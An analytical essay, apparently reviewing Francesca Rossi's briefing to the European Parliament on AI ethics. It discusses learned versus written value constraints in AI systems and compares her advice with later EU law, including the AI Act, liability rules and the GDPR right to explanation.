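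A further component, the orchestrator, chose one of the two policies at every step. During training it received a reward of the form

λ × (constraint reward) + (1 − λ) × (game reward)

where each reward includes what the agent can expect later in the game. At λ = 0 only the score counts, and at λ = 1 only the constraint. At moderate values the orchestrator learned to use the constrained policy whenever a ghost was scared and the score-seeking policy the rest of the time. It was cautious only when breaking the rule was possible. An observer could also see which policy was in control at any moment, though not why that policy had picked a particular move.

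The experiment shows that an agent can learn a prohibition from examples and still pursue another goal. But the researchers had made the prohibition easy to learn. The examples came from a program that they had trained with a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and that made a few random moves to imitate human error. They also gave the learning method only four quantities to weigh, including the number of ghosts eaten. Medical ethics would be harder to learn, because nobody can reduce it to four quantities in advance and doctors disagree with one another.

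People also chose the value of λ, and a small change in it greatly changed the agent's behavior. At 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and at 0.22 it ate almost none. Researchers can find such a threshold in a game by trying different settings, but a hospital could not safely find one by experimenting on patients.

The group published a later version in 2019 with "ethical values" in its title. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, object that calling the agent's behaviour moral has no principled basis, because the rewards it inferred from the demonstrations mix the penalty for eating ghosts with ordinary game goals such as winning. This may not matter to an engineer who only wants the agent to leave the ghosts alone. The objection is more serious for an ethics module that learns from doctors, because much of what doctors do reflects habit, cost or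 the layout of the ward, and the module would have to separate these influences from their ethics.

Written rules can produce the same conduct. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gave a Pac-Man agent explicit norms about "benevolence" and a logic program to check its moves against them, and this agent also left the ghosts alone. When people can state a rule this clearly, learning it from examples has little advantage.

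### Values in current systems

Developers of general-purpose models now usually put values into the model itself. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a "Model Spec". In 2022, Anthropic described a method in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and then judges which of two answers fits them better. The company trains the model on the results. This method resembles the mixture Banavar recommended, because people write the principles and the model learns from examples how to apply them.

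The main difference from Rossi's proposal is that the values are spread through the same billions of numbers as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry, rather than kept in a separate part of the system, so an inspector cannot take them out and read them. The published document records what the company intended, and only testing can show how far the model follows it.

Developers still use separate components as filters. Meta's Llama Guard, a model released in 2023, checks both the user's request and the reply against a list of prohibited categories, which developers can adapt to their product. In 2025 Anthropic reported a test of similar filters on 10,000 prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. With the filters, the share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. Like the module Rossi proposed, such filters are easier to inspect and replace than trained-in values.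 They do much less than her module would have done, since a filter that can block instructions for making a weapon would not rank tablets above surgery for a frail patient.

No common ethics API has emerged. A hospital that wants an adviser to follow medical ethics typically writes instructions for a general model in ordinary language, and must itself test whether the model follows them. Companies have also been more cautious than Banavar about learning from daily practice. They revise their published principles by hand and then train new models on them, so a bad habit among doctors does not automatically become a rule. The drawback is that the company decides the final wording, whereas Rossi wanted the core of a medical adviser's ethics to come from the medical profession.

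## The advice on regulation compared with later EU law

Companies and professional bodies can write ethical principles for AI, but only legislators can make them binding on everyone. Rossi asked legislators for rules that would prevent unsafe development without giving up AI's benefits, and for some assurance that systems were safe and fair. She warned that technology moves faster than regulators and recommended dialogue with industry, but did not propose any specific legal rule.

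This advice is weak because it is too general for many people to disagree with. Rossi did not explain how to recognise too much or too little regulation, so a legislator who wanted to ban a use of AI and one who wanted to leave it alone could both have quoted her.

### From five practices to legal duties

Three later EU documents address many of the same issues as the briefing. In February 2017 the Parliament adopted its resolution on robots by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The High-Level Expert Group, which the Commission appointed in 2018, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in 2019, setting out seven requirements. The AI Act of 2024 applies its most demanding requirements to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, these include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or rates borrowers.

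| Rossi's practice | 2017 resolution | 2019 guidelines | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with norms and values | Engineers should respect dignity, freedom and justice | Human agency and oversight; societal and environmental well-being | Human oversight |
| Algorithmic responsibility | Reasons for decisions that greatly affect people; a "black box" recorder in advanced robots | Transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; accountability | Logs, instructions for users, checks for bias in data |
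| Compliance with law and policy | Ethics review of research; registration of advanced robots | Lawfulness assumed, not covered in detail | Assessment before sale, quality management, registration |
| Integrity of data and systems | Safety; a means of switching robots off | Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |
| Protection of privacy | Consistency with the GDPR | Privacy and data governance | Mostly left to the GDPR |

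The briefing's advice and later EU law match least closely on values. The AI Act requires that a person can oversee a high-risk system and stop it, but it does not require the system itself to act on human values, and it contains nothing like the ethics module.

The AI Act also requires more than Rossi recommended. She wrote that developers should look for bias, while the Act sets out specific duties that an inspector can check. A company that sells software for sorting job applications will have to examine its training data for bias, document how the software works, build in automatic logs and let a recruiter override the result. Before selling the software, the company must assess it against these requirements and register it. An employer who uses it must tell applicants about it and assign a competent person to oversee it.

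The AI Act also contains several things that Rossi did not foresee:

- The Commission lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Rossi did not name any use that legislators should forbid.
- The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, so a spam filter has almost no duties and a credit-scoring program has many.
- Developers of general-purpose models must document them and publish a summary of the training data. Those with the most capable models must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents.
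- A company that uses a banned practice faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other breaches the limits are €15 million and 3%.

The risk levels address the problem Rossi raised in a practical way by allowing strict rules for dangerous uses and light ones for the rest. The history of the rules on general-purpose models supports her warning about the speed of technology. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on these models to the Commission's 2021 proposal. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while both institutions were still working on the text.

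### Who pays for harm

Rossi did not discuss who should pay when an AI system causes harm, although this was the central legal question in Delvaux's draft. The European Parliament's committee report held that developers must accept legal liability for the quality of what they produce. It also held that they must build in security and ethics "at the outset", which Rossi's briefing does cover.

In the 2017 resolution, the Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, a victim would have to prove only the damage, the robot's harmful behaviour and the link between them. Under the other approach, whoever was best placed to reduce the risk would be liable. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. In a 2018 open letter,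 Nevejans and many other experts urged the Commission to reject that status because it could let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Parliament dropped the idea in 2020.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in September 2022. Victims would still have had to show that someone was at fault, but courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases courts could also have presumed that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

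The new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, fills part of the gap. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. If a faulty update makes an AI cancer adviser recommend the wrong treatment, an injured patient can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. Where the technology makes a defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume one if it seems likely.

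If a bank's program wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person cannot claim under the directive, which covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. They must rely on national law or the GDPR, and will first need to find out why the program refused them.

### The right to explanation

Rossi's most specific legal claim was that the GDPR would give people a right to such an explanation. She took it from Goodman and Flaxman, who wrote in 2016 that the law "will" effectively create the right. When *AI Magazine* published their paper in 2017, they had changed "will" to "may".

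In between, three other Oxford researchers, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi, had argued that the right to an explanation did not exist. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone. It lets the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision, but it does not mention an explanation. Only recital 71 does, and it is part of the law's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights. The Parliament had wanted the binding text to provide for an explanation, but the negotiators left it out of the final version.

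The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi took this to mean a general description of the system, which a company could write before making any decisions. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in 2017 that information is hardly meaningful unless it helps people understand a decision well enough to contest it.

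The EU Court of Justice largely settled the dispute in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked how the check worked, and the credit agency refused to give enough detail, citing trade secrets. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used on their data.

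A complicated formula would not meet this duty, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how different data would have changed the result. Wachter and Mittelstadt had proposed such explanations in 2017, with Chris Russell. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

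Rossi's claim therefore turned out to be closer to the law than her critics' reading. But she presented her interpretation as settled more than eight years before courts confirmed it, and legislators about to write new rules needed to know that it was uncertain.

The ruling is also limited to decisions that a machine makes alone, whereas most of the systems Rossi described advise professionals. The Court had widened this category in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A loan decision probably still falls outside the rule if the loan officer seriously weighs other evidence.

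Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by giving people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the part that certain high-risk systems played in a decision, even when a person made the final choice. The right covers only uses on a particular list in the Act, which includes credit scoring but not most medical advice, since medical devices generally become high-risk by another route. A borrower could therefore ask a bank to explain the program's role, but a cancer patient would usually have no such right under Article 86.

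It is unclear whether the borrower can use that right yet, because Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The GDPR may also change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reported in October that member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules. They must still negotiate that position with the Parliament.

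### The AI Act in December 2026

The first eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). The ninth ban, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December.

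The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they will start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

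The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) blames late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, in its preamble, for a burden "heavier than expected". A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research reports that European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026.

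The Omnibus also changed some of the duties. Companies must now help their staff learn about AI but need not ensure that staff know enough about it. Legislators moved most of the rules for AI in machinery into machinery law. They also let developers and users of any AI system process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. This makes Rossi's recommendation easier to follow, since a developer cannot easily tell whether a program disadvantages an ethnic group without knowing who belongs to it.

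Whether this confirms her warning about excessive regulation is disputed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus made mostly superficial changes and gained time. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* also concludes that the core obligations survived, but describes the changes as a targeted intervention.

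The delay suggests bad planning, since the EU set a date for compliance before companies had the standards they needed. It is poor evidence that the duties are excessive, because companies have not yet had to carry them out.

The delay also has a drawback that fits Rossi's other warning, about too little regulation. A job applicant rejected by biased software in early 2027 will be able to rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the AI Act's duties will not yet apply to the employer. Software already on the market when those duties begin will generally be exempt until its design changes significantly. High-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 at the latest.

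### Influence or resemblance

Rossi helped to write the 2019 guidelines as one of the expert group's 52 members, listed with IBM as her employer. Their resemblance to her briefing is therefore weak evidence that she had predicted where European policy was going.

Another member, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, complained in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the group had only four ethicists and that industry was heavily represented. He and a colleague had drafted "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, including lethal autonomous weapons and state scoring of citizens. He wrote that the group replaced these with milder "critical concerns" under pressure from industry members. He called the process "ethics washing", meaning a show of ethics that helps companies avoid binding rules, though he also thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

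The group's next report weakens part of Metzinger's complaint. In June 2019 the same members, including those from industry, recommended a ban on mass scoring of individuals. The AI Act now prohibits social scoring, so the guidelines evidently did not prevent binding rules. His complaint is stronger on weapons, because the Act does not cover military AI.

The guidelines have a documented link to the law, since the AI Act's preamble refers to their seven principles. So Rossi probably had some influence on EU policy as a member of the group, though nobody can separate her contribution from those of her 51 colleagues.

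There is much less evidence of the briefing's own influence. Delvaux's draft already contained the ethical charter and the main ideas on liability in May 2016, five months before the briefing. The preamble to the 2017 resolution cites a study on the ethics of cyber-physical systems but not Rossi. The European Parliament's 2020 study *The ethics of artificial intelligence* begins with the benefits of AI, as Rossi's briefing does, but takes its definition of AI from the Commission. Legislators may still have read the briefing or remembered a conversation with her, but such influence would leave no record.

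Shared principles do not prove influence either. In 2019 Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena compared 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines from around the world and found transparency in 73 and privacy in 47. Any two documents on the subject were likely to share much of Rossi's list, even if neither had influenced the other.

### Rossi's and IBM's later positions

Rossi later took a somewhat more definite position on regulation. In April 2023, as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, she signed a letter with many of its former presidents. They asked governments to regulate applications of AI, encourage good risk assessment and stop criminal uses. The briefing had not mentioned the danger of criminal uses. They also called for more research and cooperation, but did not ask for a halt to development.

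IBM's corporate position is similar but more detailed. In 2020 the company called for "precision regulation", with stricter rules for riskier uses. In September 2023 its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, opposed government licensing of AI and argued that those who create and deploy it should be accountable for harm, not immune from liability. Rossi did not address licensing or liability in her letter.

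The AI Act follows this approach for most systems by regulating them according to their use, so the same program can be high-risk in a bank and almost unregulated in a video game. The exception is general-purpose models, whose developers have duties regardless of how their customers use them.
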